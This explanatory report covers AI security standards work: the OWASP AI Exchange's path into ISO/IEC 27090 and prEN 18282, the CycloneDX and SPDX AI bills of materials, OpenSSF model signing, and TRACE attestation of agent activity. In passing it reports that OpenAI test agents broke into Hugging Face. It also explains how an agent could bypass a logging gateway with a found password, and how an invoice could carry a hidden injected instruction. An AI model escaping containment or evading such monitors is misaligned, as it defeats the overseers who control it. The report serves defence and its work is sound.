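The first controls are ordinary security measures for the place where the data is stored. *(Gen)AI security & privacy controls* (van der Veer, 2024), a presentation hosted by ITU, lists DEV SECURITY and SEGREGATE DATA among them, along with SUPPLY CHAIN MANAGE for data that comes from outside. If the intruder gets past these, data scientists can still try to counter the attack. Under DATA QUALITY CONTROL, they might notice several hundred payments with the same unusual code, and under POISON ROBUST MODEL, they choose a training method that makes the model less sensitive to a small number of bad examples.

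The remaining controls are meant for cases where the poisoning has succeeded. CONTINUOUS VALIDATION means testing the model repeatedly, though here a test would reveal the problem only if it included the code. OVERSIGHT limits the damage whether or not anyone has found the cause. The bank could require an employee to approve every payment above a certain amount, whatever the model concludes. The guide is only advisory, so the bank would choose the amount itself.

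### Why the authors waive their copyright

The OWASP AI Exchange publishes its text under CC0 and asks for credit where possible, but does not require it. It uses CC0 because its aim, according to its *AI Exchange Charter*, is "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards". The charter names ISO/IEC 27090 and the EU's AI Act as destinations for the text.

A standards committee can use outside text only if its parent body may edit that text and sell it under its own copyright. CEN and CENELEC, for example, reserve all rights of exploitation for their national members. Under CC BY, a committee could use the Exchange's text but would have to credit it and indicate any changes. A share-alike licence, which requires people to publish adaptations on the same terms, would rule out the usual sale under "all rights reserved". Without any licence, the committee would need permission from every author.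 CC0 removes these obstacles, so an editor can paste a paragraph on data poisoning into a draft and rewrite it without crediting anyone.

The waiver covers only rights that the authors own, however. The Exchange does not ask for a contributor agreement like CoSAI's in its contribution guidelines, although the people it lists include employees of Accenture, IBM, UBS and OpenAI. If an employer owns the copyright in what one of them wrote, that person cannot waive it. The risk is small for a few sentences of general advice, but any body that sells the text takes it on.

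### The liaison with CEN-CENELEC

JTC 21 is CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on artificial intelligence. Its Working Group 5 is drafting prEN 18282, the cybersecurity standard for the AI Act, and follows ISO's work on 27090. Van der Veer was already representing the Netherlands there when OWASP applied for a liaison in January 2024.

Van der Veer (2024), in *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*, told OWASP's board on 29 May that the application had gone to a vote and passed after six weeks. The voters in CEN and CENELEC are national standards organisations, including those of the United Kingdom and Türkiye, rather than governments. OWASP had already signed the agreement, but in early July van der Veer was still waiting for confirmation that the signature had arrived. OWASP pays about $700 a year per working group for the usual liaison rights, which do not include a vote.

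He told the board frankly why OWASP needed the status. Its involvement had "depended completely" on him personally. Some participants in CEN and CENELEC had asked what OWASP was, and they did not always take it seriously because it was not an official standards organisation. With a liaison, they would no longer see the material as the work of "Rob and his team", and colleagues could stand in for him. He also promised the board good publicity, which he mentioned in most of his messages on the subject.

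OWASP was not well prepared for its new role. Its treasurer, Bil Corry, asked whether to form a committee and who would direct the volunteers. In July the board decided that a separate project should coordinate OWASP's links with standards bodies. Van der Veer asked to stay out of it to concentrate on the drafting, and suggested two other candidates. When CEN and CENELEC wanted to announce the partnership, van der Veer (2024) asked the board on 18 September for someone to provide a short quotation. OWASP's executive director supplied one on 30 October, after several reminders.

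During that exchange, board member Sam Stepanyan wrote of "yet another OWASP project becoming a European (and an International) Standard". This overstated the outcome, because a liaison does not turn the guide itself into a standard.

OWASP has since become better organised. Its *ISO Liaison Working Group* page explains how volunteers are to connect OWASP's guidance with ISO's standards. According to OWASP, the group's chair, Matt Houseman, represents it in the ISO/IEC working group that wrote 27090. At a conference in Vienna in June 2026, he invited newcomers to join the work, as OWASP's *Shaping international security standards* (2026) announced.

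OWASP also hosts MOSAIC, the coordination group that CoSAI joined in May 2026. In *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP*, van der Veer (2026) asked the board to speed up approval of the project because he did not want any of the other organisations to start a rival repository. Two years earlier, he had worried about whether committees would take OWASP seriously.

The liaison also gives people outside Europe a way to comment on a European draft. The Exchange credits 17 contributors with reviewing the AI Act standard in the summer of 2026. Nine are in the United States, including one who works for OpenAI, and two are in Nigeria. Their comments reach the committee through OWASP, but only the European national bodies can vote.

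### How much the committees used

The Exchange says it contributed 70 pages each to prEN 18282 and ISO/IEC 27090, and that it "shaped" both. Van der Veer went further in a February 2024 presentation, saying JTC 21 had adopted the Exchange's content "verbatim" for the AI Act. In *OWASP's role in standardization*, van der Veer (2025) told the board that OWASP had successfully contributed its framework to both documents and that the working group had approved the European draft for consultation.

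The page counts cover only what OWASP sent. The draft of 27090 that ISO/IEC (2025) put to the vote had 46 pages in total, and in the May 2026 draft of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, the bibliography begins on page 55. Unless OWASP's pages were much shorter than those of a standard, both committees must have cut or condensed its material considerably, even if they used nothing else.

"Verbatim" may have been accurate for a working draft in early 2024, but it is weak evidence of what was in the draft that CEN's members received for comment 27 months later. By then the working group had revised the text, and the Commission and the member countries had commented on it.

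The European draft's definitions of data poisoning and model theft cite the ISO/IEC draft as their source, with small changes. Neither the definitions nor the foreword, which names the working group, credits OWASP. The lack of credit is weak evidence against OWASP's claim, because CC0 doesn't require credit and text that reached the European draft through ISO's would cite ISO. However, the European draft's structure is based more on the AI Act than on the Exchange. For data poisoning, it lists measures to prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control, the same verbs used in the Act's article on cybersecurity.

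JTC 21 has 17 organisations with partner or liaison status, including the European Trade Union Confederation, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, which describes another of the committee's drafts. The Exchange's description of its own liaison as "unique" therefore needs some qualification. In SC 27, the subcommittee responsible for 27090, ISO lists OWASP and OASIS in category C, the level of a single working group, and the Cloud Security Alliance in category A.

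Van der Veer's own roles are better evidence of influence. His employer, Software Improvement Group, describes him as the elected co-editor of prEN 18282 and as an expert member and author for 27090. An editor prepares the text that everyone else comments on, which probably matters more than a liaison's right to submit proposals. Neither his employer nor SANS, a partner of the Exchange that has repeated its claims, is a neutral source. But the roles are specific enough that other committee members could easily contradict a false account of them.

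The Exchange therefore probably contributed substantially to both documents. But ISO keeps SC 27's working documents behind a members' login, so outsiders cannot see how the experts changed OWASP's submissions at each stage or how much of the original text survives.

### ISO/IEC 27090 as published

ISO/IEC (2026) published the first edition of ISO/IEC 27090 as an International Standard on 14 October 2026. SC 27's Working Group 4 had begun the project in 2022, and ISO/IEC took comments on the committee draft until 21 March 2024. According to ISO/IEC, the enquiry vote closed on 10 July 2025 and the text reached the final-draft stage on 12 March 2026.

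The standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, with about a page on each, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a commentary by the company IsecT. Each entry describes the attack, its possible consequences, and how to detect it and reduce the harm. The list includes poisoning, evasion (inputs crafted to make a model decide wrongly), model theft, prompt injection and output that carries an attack into another system. The Exchange covers all of these too. This overlap is consistent with OWASP's account but doesn't prove it, because researchers had been using most of the terms for years.

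27090 is guidance, even though it is an International Standard and ISO and IEC dropped the word "guidance" from its title between the 2025 draft and the published edition. Its stated aim is to provide information that helps organisations understand threats, detect them and limit their effects.

ISO27001security criticises the standard for focusing on deliberate attacks and largely ignoring accidents, design flaws and insiders. Another of its posts, *AI security standard 27090*, complains about how long the standard took, but accepts that the delay comes from the effort of getting so many parties to agree. The project began in the year ChatGPT appeared, and the standard came out four years later.

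The Exchange can respond much faster than ISO. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A contributor has since added the incident to the guide's section on confining agents, along with a control for isolating the services an agent may use. The final draft of 27090 dates from June, so ISO's experts would need an amendment or a new edition to add the same material.

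### Free text in a paid standard

Some volunteers may reasonably ask why they should write for free what firms must then buy. OWASP pays an annual fee for its seat in the European working group, and contributors who want to see how their text was used must also pay, unless a national body provides access. The German standards organisation DIN offered the final draft of 27090 (ISO/IEC, 2026) from €233.60.

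The original guide remains free because its authors cannot revoke a CC0 waiver. If OWASP closed the website, anyone could put the guide back online. The authors can also bring their standards work back into the Exchange, and one of their priorities for 2026 was to do so with their research for the AI Act standard. They may reuse their own research and wording, but not the sentences that others wrote in committee.

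This reply is convincing for a firm that only wants to protect its systems. The guide is far longer than the standard, more recent, and free to copy into a company's own manual. It is less useful to buyers who are paying mainly for a standard's official status. A supplier whose customer has named ISO/IEC 27090 in a contract needs the exact text that the customer has in mind. If prEN 18282 becomes a harmonised standard, the legal presumption will attach only to the official version.

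Volunteers who object to this cannot legally prevent it, since they gave up that control when they contributed. Van der Veer answers that the committee needed outside experts on a difficult subject, and that AI systems would be safer if OWASP supplied them. That seems right, though it is only a partial answer. A volunteer who cares more about the quality of the standard than about who sells it has little reason to complain.

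### Patents

CC0 grants no patent rights. Suppose an engineer adds a paragraph to the Exchange about a way of training models to resist poisoned data that the engineer's employer has patented. Any reader may reprint the paragraph, but the employer could still demand a royalty from a reader who trains a model that way. The Exchange doesn't ask its contributors for a non-assertion covenant like the one in OASIS's rules.

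The gap rarely matters while the text remains guidance, but it would matter if a committee made the patented technique compulsory. CEN and CENELEC ask everyone who receives prEN 18282 to report relevant patents they know of, and ISO and IEC apply their common patent policy. But the employer of someone who edited the Exchange on GitHub may not take part in either committee, so it might never see the draft or promise to license the patent on any terms.

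## CycloneDX and SPDX: two routes from a free format to an international standard

CycloneDX and its main rival, SPDX, are formats for bills of materials, which list the parts of a piece of software. Both began as free community projects and can now describe AI models. CycloneDX is an OWASP project, like the AI Exchange, but patents matter more to it because programmers build the specification into their software. OWASP took CycloneDX to Ecma International, an industry association that publishes standards, while the Linux Foundation took SPDX to ISO and IEC.

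### What a bill of materials for an AI system lists

An ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) lists each software library in a product, with its version and supplier. When someone discovers a flaw in a library, a company can search its SBOMs to find the products that use that library. A bill of materials for an AI system also lists the models and the data used to develop them.

Suppose an insurer downloads an open model and fine-tunes it (trains it further on new examples) to sort claims. A shortened entry for the result might look like this:

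| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | claims-sorter 2.1 |
| Producer | The insurer's data science team |
| Hash of the weights (SHA-256) | 9f2c…41ab |
| Base model | open-base-8b, version 3, hash 77d0…e5c3, from a public repository |
| Training data | public-claims-2024, hash 1b6e…90fa; 40,000 of the insurer's own letters, which contain personal data |
| Software dependencies | model-loader 4.2 |
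| Licences | Base model: Apache License 2.0; public data: CC BY 4.0; letters: internal use only |
| Known limitation | Unreliable on handwritten letters |

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different code. If someone has swapped the weights, their hash won't match the one in the bill, so the insurer will notice before loading them. The other fields help mainly after someone finds a problem elsewhere. If researchers discover that someone poisoned public-claims-2024, the insurer can search its bills for every model trained on that data. If the base model turns out to contain a backdoor, the insurer can search for models that may have inherited it. If model-loader 4.2 has a flaw that lets a malicious file run programs, the insurer knows which systems to update.

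A hash cannot reveal poisoning that happened before the hash was computed. It also doesn't help against an attacker who can replace both the model and the bill, which is one reason to sign them. A firm that rents a model over the internet never receives the weights, so it cannot compute their hash. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) advises whoever writes the bill to mark the hash as unknown in such cases. It also warns that a bill does not secure the supply chain by itself and that firms need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

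### CycloneDX and Ecma

CycloneDX dates from 2017. It lists a model as a component of a system, alongside program libraries and devices. The model's entry can include a model card, which describes its parameters, training data, test results and limitations in a structured form. OWASP calls a document that lists models in this way a machine-learning bill of materials.

Ecma International is best known for the standard behind JavaScript. Its handbook, *Memento 2025* (2025), lists five classes of member, including small companies and non-profit organisations, but only ordinary members vote in the General Assembly, which approves standards. The CycloneDX project calls its format "the international standard" for bills of materials, but countries vote in ISO and IEC and not in Ecma, which in that respect is closer to a consortium such as OASIS.

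Ecma's General Assembly ratified CycloneDX 1.6 on 26 June 2024, according to the CycloneDX project, and Ecma published it as the first edition of ECMA-424. That version already covered AI models. Its main additions, according to CycloneDX's *Releases* page, were an inventory of cryptographic assets and a format for attestations, which lets suppliers declare that a product meets a standard. The second edition, Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (December 2025), defines version 1.7 and includes machine-learning models in its scope. The project had released version 1.7 on 21 October, according to the security company Encryption Consulting, so Ecma adopted it within about ten weeks.

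Ecma's general patent rules allow members to charge reasonable royalties. The General Assembly tried out a royalty-free policy for the JavaScript committee in 2013 and made it an option throughout Ecma in 2015 (Ecma International, *Extension of the RF Ecma Patent Policy Option*, 2019). Under the current version (Ecma International, 2018), Ecma can designate a whole committee as royalty-free, and the royalty-free terms override the general rules. TC54, the committee responsible for CycloneDX, works under this policy. Ecma International says the committee intends to avoid patents or use only royalty-free ones.

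Ecma International's *Opt Out Form for the Ecma Royalty Free Patent Policy*, whose wording dates from the experiment, still lets a member exclude a patent from its free licence for a particular draft. The member may then offer licences on reasonable terms or promise nothing. "Royalty-free" is therefore the committee's default, not a guarantee, and a careful implementer would check whether anyone had opted out. But the form requires the member to identify the patent or declare an unpublished application. Under this rule, the companies that stopped Internet Video Coding with blank statements would have had to be more specific, and the engineers might then have designed around their patents.

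OWASP's volunteers and TC54 develop the format together on GitHub. Contributors must accept Ecma's terms on intellectual property, a condition the AI Exchange does not have. They usually do this by becoming a member's delegate or, in some cases, an invited expert, according to Ecma International's *Software and system transparency*, a page for one of TC54's task groups.

The CycloneDX project planned to release version 2.0 in autumn 2026 and expected Ecma's approval in December. Among other things, the new version can record which tools an AI agent may call, where a human must approve its actions, and what it has actually done. This partly answers a criticism in a policy memo. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) points out that a bill of materials shows what a system consists of but not how it is behaving at a given moment, and that an agent may connect to outside tools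 while it runs. By comparing an agent's permitted tools with its recorded actions, a security team could notice that it had used the billing system without permission, provided that its actions had been recorded accurately.

### SPDX and ISO

SPDX originally stood for Software Package Data Exchange. A Linux Foundation project designed it to help companies exchange information about the licences, origin and security of the software they use. In June 2020 its technical team was preparing version 2.2.1 for ISO. According to SPDX's *Technical Team/Minutes/2020-06-23* (2020), the team expected the process to take up to a year and thought version 3.0 might be ready by then.

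The estimate for ISO was nearly right. The Joint Development Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that JTC 1 had recognised as a PAS submitter, put the specification forward. Its role was formal, since the SPDX working group writes the text. The national bodies voted between 8 December 2020 and 2 March 2021, according to the draft from ISO (2020). ISO and IEC published the specification as ISO/IEC 5962:2021 on 24 August 2021, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS, *ISO/IEC 5962:2021*, 2021).

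SPDX 3.0 took until April 2024. In 2021 the SPDX project merged its work with that of a group at the Object Management Group (OMG), another industry consortium, and the two groups sometimes disagreed. They also widened the format to cover AI models, data sets and the way software is built, and renamed it System Package Data Exchange.

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group wrote the AI part of SPDX. The group held weekly video meetings that anyone could join and made decisions by consensus. By May 2024, 92 people had taken part in 82 meetings, though only 20 had attended more than six. The group considered 103 possible fields for two profiles, each a set of fields on one subject that users can add to the core format. It kept 20 for the AI profile and 18 for the Dataset profile, although the paper gives the total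 as 36 rather than 38.

The AI profile includes fields for a model's training, limitations, safety risks and energy use. The Dataset profile covers how people collected and cleaned the data, any known bias, and whether it contains sensitive personal information. Hashes and suppliers' names belong to the core format. Only 11 of the new fields are compulsory, because the group preferred a short list that projects could fill in over a complete one that they would ignore.

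The ISO vote on SPDX 3.0 opened on 16 March 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 5962* (2026), and DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 5962* (2026) gives 8 June as the end of the German public enquiry. ISO lists the voting as closed and the new edition as still under development. Until the new edition is published, a customer whose contract requires ISO/IEC 5962:2021 is asking for SPDX 2.2.1, which lacks the AI and Dataset profiles.

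### How the two routes compare

| | CycloneDX through Ecma | SPDX through ISO and IEC |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | Version 1.7: about ten weeks at most from release to adoption | Version 2.2.1: eight and a half months from the start of voting to publication. Version 3.0: almost 26 months from release to the end of voting |
| Who votes | Ecma's ordinary members | National Bodies |
| Patent promise | Royalty-free licences from committee members, except for patents they exclude | Royalty-free licences from SPDX contributors; ISO and IEC add no such promise |
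| Text | Free to read online | SPDX's version is free; ISO charges for its draft of version 3.0 |
| Later versions | OWASP and TC54 write them; Ecma approves each edition | The SPDX working group writes them; each ISO edition needs a new vote |

Voting accounts for little of the difference in time. National Bodies had 12 weeks to vote on SPDX 3.0, but the ballot started 23 months after the specification's release. During those months, the SPDX technical team's notes listed the ISO version as separate work still in development. A consortium that wants a faster result from ISO may therefore save more time by writing its specification in a form it can submit immediately than by getting a shorter ballot.

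While ISO's edition stayed the same, the SPDX project published versions 2.2.2 and 2.3, which never became ISO standards. SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) reported the first release candidate for version 3.1 in January 2026, almost two months before the ISO vote on 3.0 began. A vote on 3.1 would come under the Adoption Process that replaced PAS transposition in October. The OMG also has its own edition, which began as a beta in June 2024 (OMG's *System Package Data Exchange (SPDX®)* (2024)).

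Copyright causes fewer problems for these formats than for ISO/IEC 27090, because a small firm can implement either one without buying a document. ISO's draft of SPDX 3.0 costs CHF 135 and carries an "all rights reserved" notice, but the SPDX project's own specification is free and close enough to the draft that a programmer hardly needs ISO's version. IEC (2021) gives a link to download the 2021 edition. Ecma claims copyright in ECMA-424 but lets anyone read it online.

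On patents, the SPDX route depends on promises that contributors made before ISO was involved. The working group uses the Community Specification License for version 3, under which contributors license their essential patents for free. The ISO draft warns that patents may exist and disclaims responsibility for identifying them (ISO (2026)). The practical risk seems small for a format that consists mostly of named fields. It is probably greater for the methods used to sign a bill of materials than for the bill itself.

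SPDX has the stronger formal status but no clear lead over CycloneDX. Rajbahadur and colleagues note that US federal cybersecurity guidance refers to both formats. CycloneDX may also gain further formal status through Ecma, whose handbook lists Ecma standards that have ISO or European counterparts.

### Two formats and no agreed minimum

Both formats can describe a model, its data and its software. Rajbahadur and colleagues, who helped to write SPDX's AI profile, say companies tend to choose SPDX for licences, provenance and governance, and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities and automating security checks. The CycloneDX project also says its format is the only bill-of-materials standard with a cryptographic inventory.

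Having two formats creates extra work for suppliers and toolmakers. A software company might sell to a bank that collects CycloneDX files and a car maker that collects SPDX files. It must then produce both or convert one into the other, and conversion loses information if the second format has no equivalent field. The draft of SPDX 3.0 includes an extension for carrying CycloneDX properties, which should reduce the loss but gives toolmakers one more feature to support.

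Nobody has agreed what a bill of materials for an AI system must contain, which is a larger problem that a merger would not solve. Friedman and Leiserson argue that, without a common minimum, customers do not know what to request and toolmakers do not know what to build. Two suppliers could both send valid CycloneDX files, one listing the training data and one omitting it, and a customer could not usefully combine them.

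Governments have made a start. The G7's cybersecurity agencies set out the idea in BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and followed it in May 2026 with a list of "minimum elements". The list has 50 fields in seven groups, although Friedman and Leiserson count 48. It covers the bill itself, the system, its models, data sets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered adding an agent's degree of autonomy but left it out, partly because countries may deal with it differently. (SPDX 3.0 already has a field for it.)

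The G7 list is voluntary and does not choose between the formats. Friedman and Leiserson object that a voluntary list cannot serve as a minimum requirement, and that fields such as "security controls" are too open-ended for firms to fill in consistently. They also criticise the G7 for not involving the public more widely in building the list, as the US government had done for ordinary software in 2021. Friedman led that earlier effort, so he is hardly neutral about the process, but the point about vague fields is right, because an insurer could truthfully answer "encryption and access controls" and its customer would learn almost nothing.

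The memo proposes a shorter list of names, versions, identifiers, hashes, suppliers and licences, along with a model's lineage and the sensitivity of its data. It postpones harder questions, such as the country a data set comes from. This seems the better starting point for tracing an attack, because finding a poisoned data set depends more on knowing its exact identity than on having a description of the system's uptime.

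In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from many other countries replaced the 2021 list with the *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The new list applies to all software, including AI. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026), organisations that develop, buy or operate software should produce and request SBOMs. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD's ACSC (2026), adds that AI systems may need further elements. A buyer can therefore cite an agreed baseline for the libraries in an AI product, but not yet for its models and data.

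Neither list is law. The law firm Morgan Lewis suggests in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that the G7 list could help companies meet some of their obligations under the EU AI Act. The Act requires technical documentation on training data and software components for some systems, but it does not require a bill of materials.

### Adoption, and how much the bills contain

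Both formats are well established for ordinary software. The CycloneDX project counts more than 300 tools that support its format, and official Python releases have come with SPDX bills of materials since version 3.14. There is less evidence of use for AI. Friedman and Leiserson mention several companies that sell AI bills of materials, two open-source projects, and more than one large contractor that claims to use such bills internally, but don't name the contractors.

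The best evidence of what such bills contain comes from Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*. They ran a generator from OWASP's GenAI Security Project on every public Hugging Face model with more than 100 downloads. The generator collects the available information about a model and writes a CycloneDX file. It produced 97,940 usable files. It also scores each file out of 100 by how many of the expected fields the file contains. The average was 54, and no model scored above 69.

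| Information | Share of files that contained it |
|---|---|
| Name, version and identifier | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Training or related data sets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

For security, the figure for data sets is the most worrying. If someone found poisoned data in a popular public data set, a search of these files could not rule out any of the roughly 59,000 models that declare no data. The reported fields also lack a hash of the weights, so even if a model had a perfect score, its users might be unable to spot a swapped file.

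The low scores are partly due to the tool. None of the 97,940 files had an entry for intended use or ethical considerations, more likely because the generator missed the information than because every developer left it out. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's methods may affect which fields appear. The scores also don't measure accuracy. Almost every file had a description, for example, but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholder text.

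Better tools could not fill all the gaps, because much of the information is not public. Rajbahadur and colleagues report that when a multinational software company tested SPDX's AI fields in 2024, automatic collection could fill only 40% of the fields for models from outside suppliers. SPDX had a place for everything on the company's own ethics and legal checklists, so the format did not cause the gaps.

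Many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data as a trade secret, so the most widely used models are likely to have some of the emptiest entries. Friedman and Leiserson want the bill of materials to mark such gaps as unknown. A buyer could then see what the supplier had declined to disclose before signing a contract, though this would not help anyone trace a poisoned data set.

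## OpenSSF Model Signing and TRACE: proving where a model came from and how it ran

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is the Open Source Security Foundation's specification for signing models. Signing makes it much harder for an attacker to swap both a model and its bill of materials, because the attacker would also need the developer's secret key. TRACE, which the Linux Foundation took on in August 2026, specifies a record of how an AI agent ran, backed by keys built into the processor.

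Programs have to follow both specifications exactly. If two companies hashed or signed the same model slightly differently, each would reject the other's signatures. Patent terms therefore matter more for these specifications than for CoSAI's advice.

### How to sign a model

OpenSSF's reason for signing models is that the team that trains a large model is generally not the team that uses it. Suppose a developer releases a language model as two weight files, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. Signing and checking the model takes four steps.

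1. The signing program computes a hash of every file, for instance with SHA-256, a US government standard.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists the path and hash of each file.
3. The developer signs the manifest with a private key. The manifest and signature go into a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
4. Before loading the model, the user's program checks the signature with the matching public key. It then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

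If an attacker changes a single number in the weights, the new hash won't match the manifest. If the attacker edits the manifest too, the signature check fails. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) explains that one signature covers the whole set of files, which can include data sets. This also stops an attacker from combining new weights with an older release's configuration file, even if both are genuine.

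OpenSSF recommends checking the signature when a model hub receives a model, when a firm selects it for an application, and when someone uses it to make another model. For example, when an insurer fine-tunes a downloaded model, the weights change and the developer's signature no longer matches, so the insurer has to check the original before fine-tuning and then sign the result itself.

### Whose signature it is

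Anyone, including an attacker, can create a key pair and produce a valid signature. Users have to decide whose signatures to accept, and CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* puts this decision before checking the signature. OMS supports several ways of linking a key to its owner. A company can use its existing certificates, or a developer can publish a public key. Publishing a key is easy, but if users download it from the same page as the model, an attacker who controls the page can replace both.

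Sigstore, another OpenSSF project, lets developers sign models without having to guard a key for years. The developer logs in through an identity provider, such as an employer's login service, and Sigstore ties the signature to that identity. When users check the model, they specify the identity and provider they expect. Sigstore also records each signing in a public log whose existing entries can't be changed. The documentation for the OMS software, *model-signing 1.1.1*, advises developers to watch the log for signatures made in their name. This matters because someone who takes over a developer's account can produce signatures that pass every check.

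A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key or identity signed these exact files, not that the model is safe. Like a hash, it can't reveal poisoning that happened before signing. The bank whose fraud detector learned to trust an odd reference code could give that detector a valid signature, and every branch would accept it. An old release with a known flaw also keeps its valid signature.

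CoSAI answers that users can reduce their trust in a signer whose claim turns out to be false. That works against a dishonest supplier, though only after the first fraud. It is less useful against poisoning, where the developer may have signed in good faith.

### Who drafted OMS and who uses it

The code behind OMS is older than the specification. The repository for Sigstore's *Model Transparency* dates from August 2023, and version 1.0 of the signing software came out in April 2025. OpenSSF formalised the signature format as OMS on 25 June 2025, and the software was at version 1.1.1 by May 2026. The four people who introduced the specification work for Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, an AI security company. They thank contributors from Red Hat, Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft.

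HiddenLayer reports that NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue, and that Google has been working on a prototype. Both companies helped to write the specification, so their use of it is better evidence that the format is practical than that the wider market has accepted it. NVIDIA also has an easier task than a public hub, which carries models from thousands of developers its users have never heard of. A valid signature from an unknown developer gives users little reason to trust a model.

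OMS relies on community formats more than on formal standards. Its signature file follows Sigstore's format, so existing Sigstore tools can handle it. Maruseac and colleagues say OpenSSF is working with CoSAI to let the signature cover other information, such as the sources of the training data and the hardware used. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* had already said the manifest could hold such details. Signing these details would make later changes to them detectable, but would not show that the developer's statements were true.

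### What TRACE records

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is meant to provide evidence of what a company does with a model after loading it, which a signed file cannot show. It originated at OPAQUE, which sells software for processing confidential data on protected hardware, and appeared at an industry conference in June 2026. On 25 August the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that OPAQUE had contributed it. The foundation named AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a state research institute in Abu Dhabi, as TRACE's other developers, but TII (2026) describes Microsoft only as a supporter.

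The evidence begins with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that some processors provide. The processor encrypts the area's memory, so the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read or change what runs inside. In a process called hardware attestation, the processor also computes a hash, called a measurement, of the software in the TEE and signs a statement that contains it. Customers can check the signature against keys the chipmaker publishes.

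A TRACE record adds information about the agent's work. The sample in *TRACE v0.1* contains the name and version of the model, a hash of the policy the agent had to follow, and a label for the sensitivity of the data. It also contains the number of calls the agent made to outside tools and a hash of the list of calls. A customer who receives the list can use the hash to check that nobody has edited it.

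### One request, from the agent to the customer

*Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes how this works in cMCP, a free program that produces such records. The program sits between an agent and the tools it reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Siddique is OPAQUE's chief platform officer.

Suppose a hospital hires a billing company, whose agent reads invoices from the hospital's database. The hospital has approved a policy that lets the agent read invoices but not diagnoses. The billing company starts cMCP in a TEE on a rented server with an AMD processor. The attestation includes a hash of the policy from the start, so the company cannot secretly substitute a laxer one.

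The agent then asks for invoice 4417. Its request goes to cMCP, which checks it against the policy and can allow it, block it or remove part of it. Here, cMCP passes the request to the database and adds an entry to a log inside the TEE. If the agent had asked for a diagnosis, cMCP would have blocked the request and logged that decision instead. cMCP then signs a record that covers the log, by default one per session. The billing company would have to change a setting to get one per request.

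The hospital can check the record without the billing company's help. It first checks AMD's signature on the attestation. It then checks that the measurement matches the version of cMCP it trusts and that the policy's hash matches the policy it approved. Last, it checks the signature on the record itself. A hospital without the expertise to do this could rely on an outside verification service, and the record can include that service's verdict.

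The record covers only what passes through cMCP. If the agent finds a database password in a file and connects directly, cMCP does not log the connection. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026), OPAQUE cited the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an example of why such evidence is necessary. But agents that escape from their test environment are unlikely to send their requests through the approved gateway. TRACE would help in such a case only if the network blocked every other route.

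The record also doesn't cover the database's side of the exchange, which Siddique lists as later work. An invoice could contain a hidden instruction, and the record would accurately show a permitted request. Mboizi (2026) points out in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* that the evidence doesn't prove that the model's decisions were correct, safe or legal.

The sample record's model entry also needs care. It names one of Anthropic's Claude models and gives a hash of the model's weights, but a billing company that rents Claude over the internet could not compute that hash. The hospital would therefore be relying on Anthropic's word, unless Anthropic ran the model in a TEE and supplied its own attestation.

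### What the customer must still trust

Siddique acknowledges that customers still have to trust the chipmaker's keys, the processor's built-in software and the program in the TEE. The scheme also assumes that the attacker has no physical access to the machine. In the TEE.fail attack, researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated AMD and Intel systems by placing a device that cost less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory. Someone with such a key could sign an attestation for software that never ran in a TEE.

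The evidence is therefore weaker if the operator owns the server. A billing company could attach such a device overnight in its own server room, but would find it hard to attach one to a machine rented from a large cloud provider. This is awkward for TII, which promotes TRACE for "sovereign AI", meaning AI on infrastructure that a country controls itself. There the operator may well have physical access to the machines, and the customer is not supposed to have to trust the operator.

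Another limit is side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as the pattern of a program's memory use, without reading the memory itself. Mboizi reports that TRACE's documentation excludes protection against them. When researchers traced memory use in Intel's TEE this way, AMD's *TDXRay* notice classed the techniques as outside what AMD's own technology is meant to prevent. Such an attack could expose the hospital's data while leaving a valid record.

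*Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes attestation at launch as well established but attestation during operation as "largely undefined". A measurement taken when cMCP starts would not show that someone had exploited a flaw in it an hour later. TRACE's log grows while the agent works, but the log's accuracy depends on a program that the processor may have measured only once.

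### The internet standards underneath

TRACE mostly combines existing formats. Several come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

| Component | Use in TRACE | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| EAT (RFC 9711) | Format of the record | IETF, published |
| RATS (RFC 9334) | Roles of the attesting machine, the verifier and the customer | IETF, published |
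| EAR | Format of the verifier's verdict | IETF draft |
| SCITT | Public log of records | IETF draft |
| SLSA | Information on how someone built the software | OpenSSF |
| SPIFFE | Identity of the running program | Open-source project |
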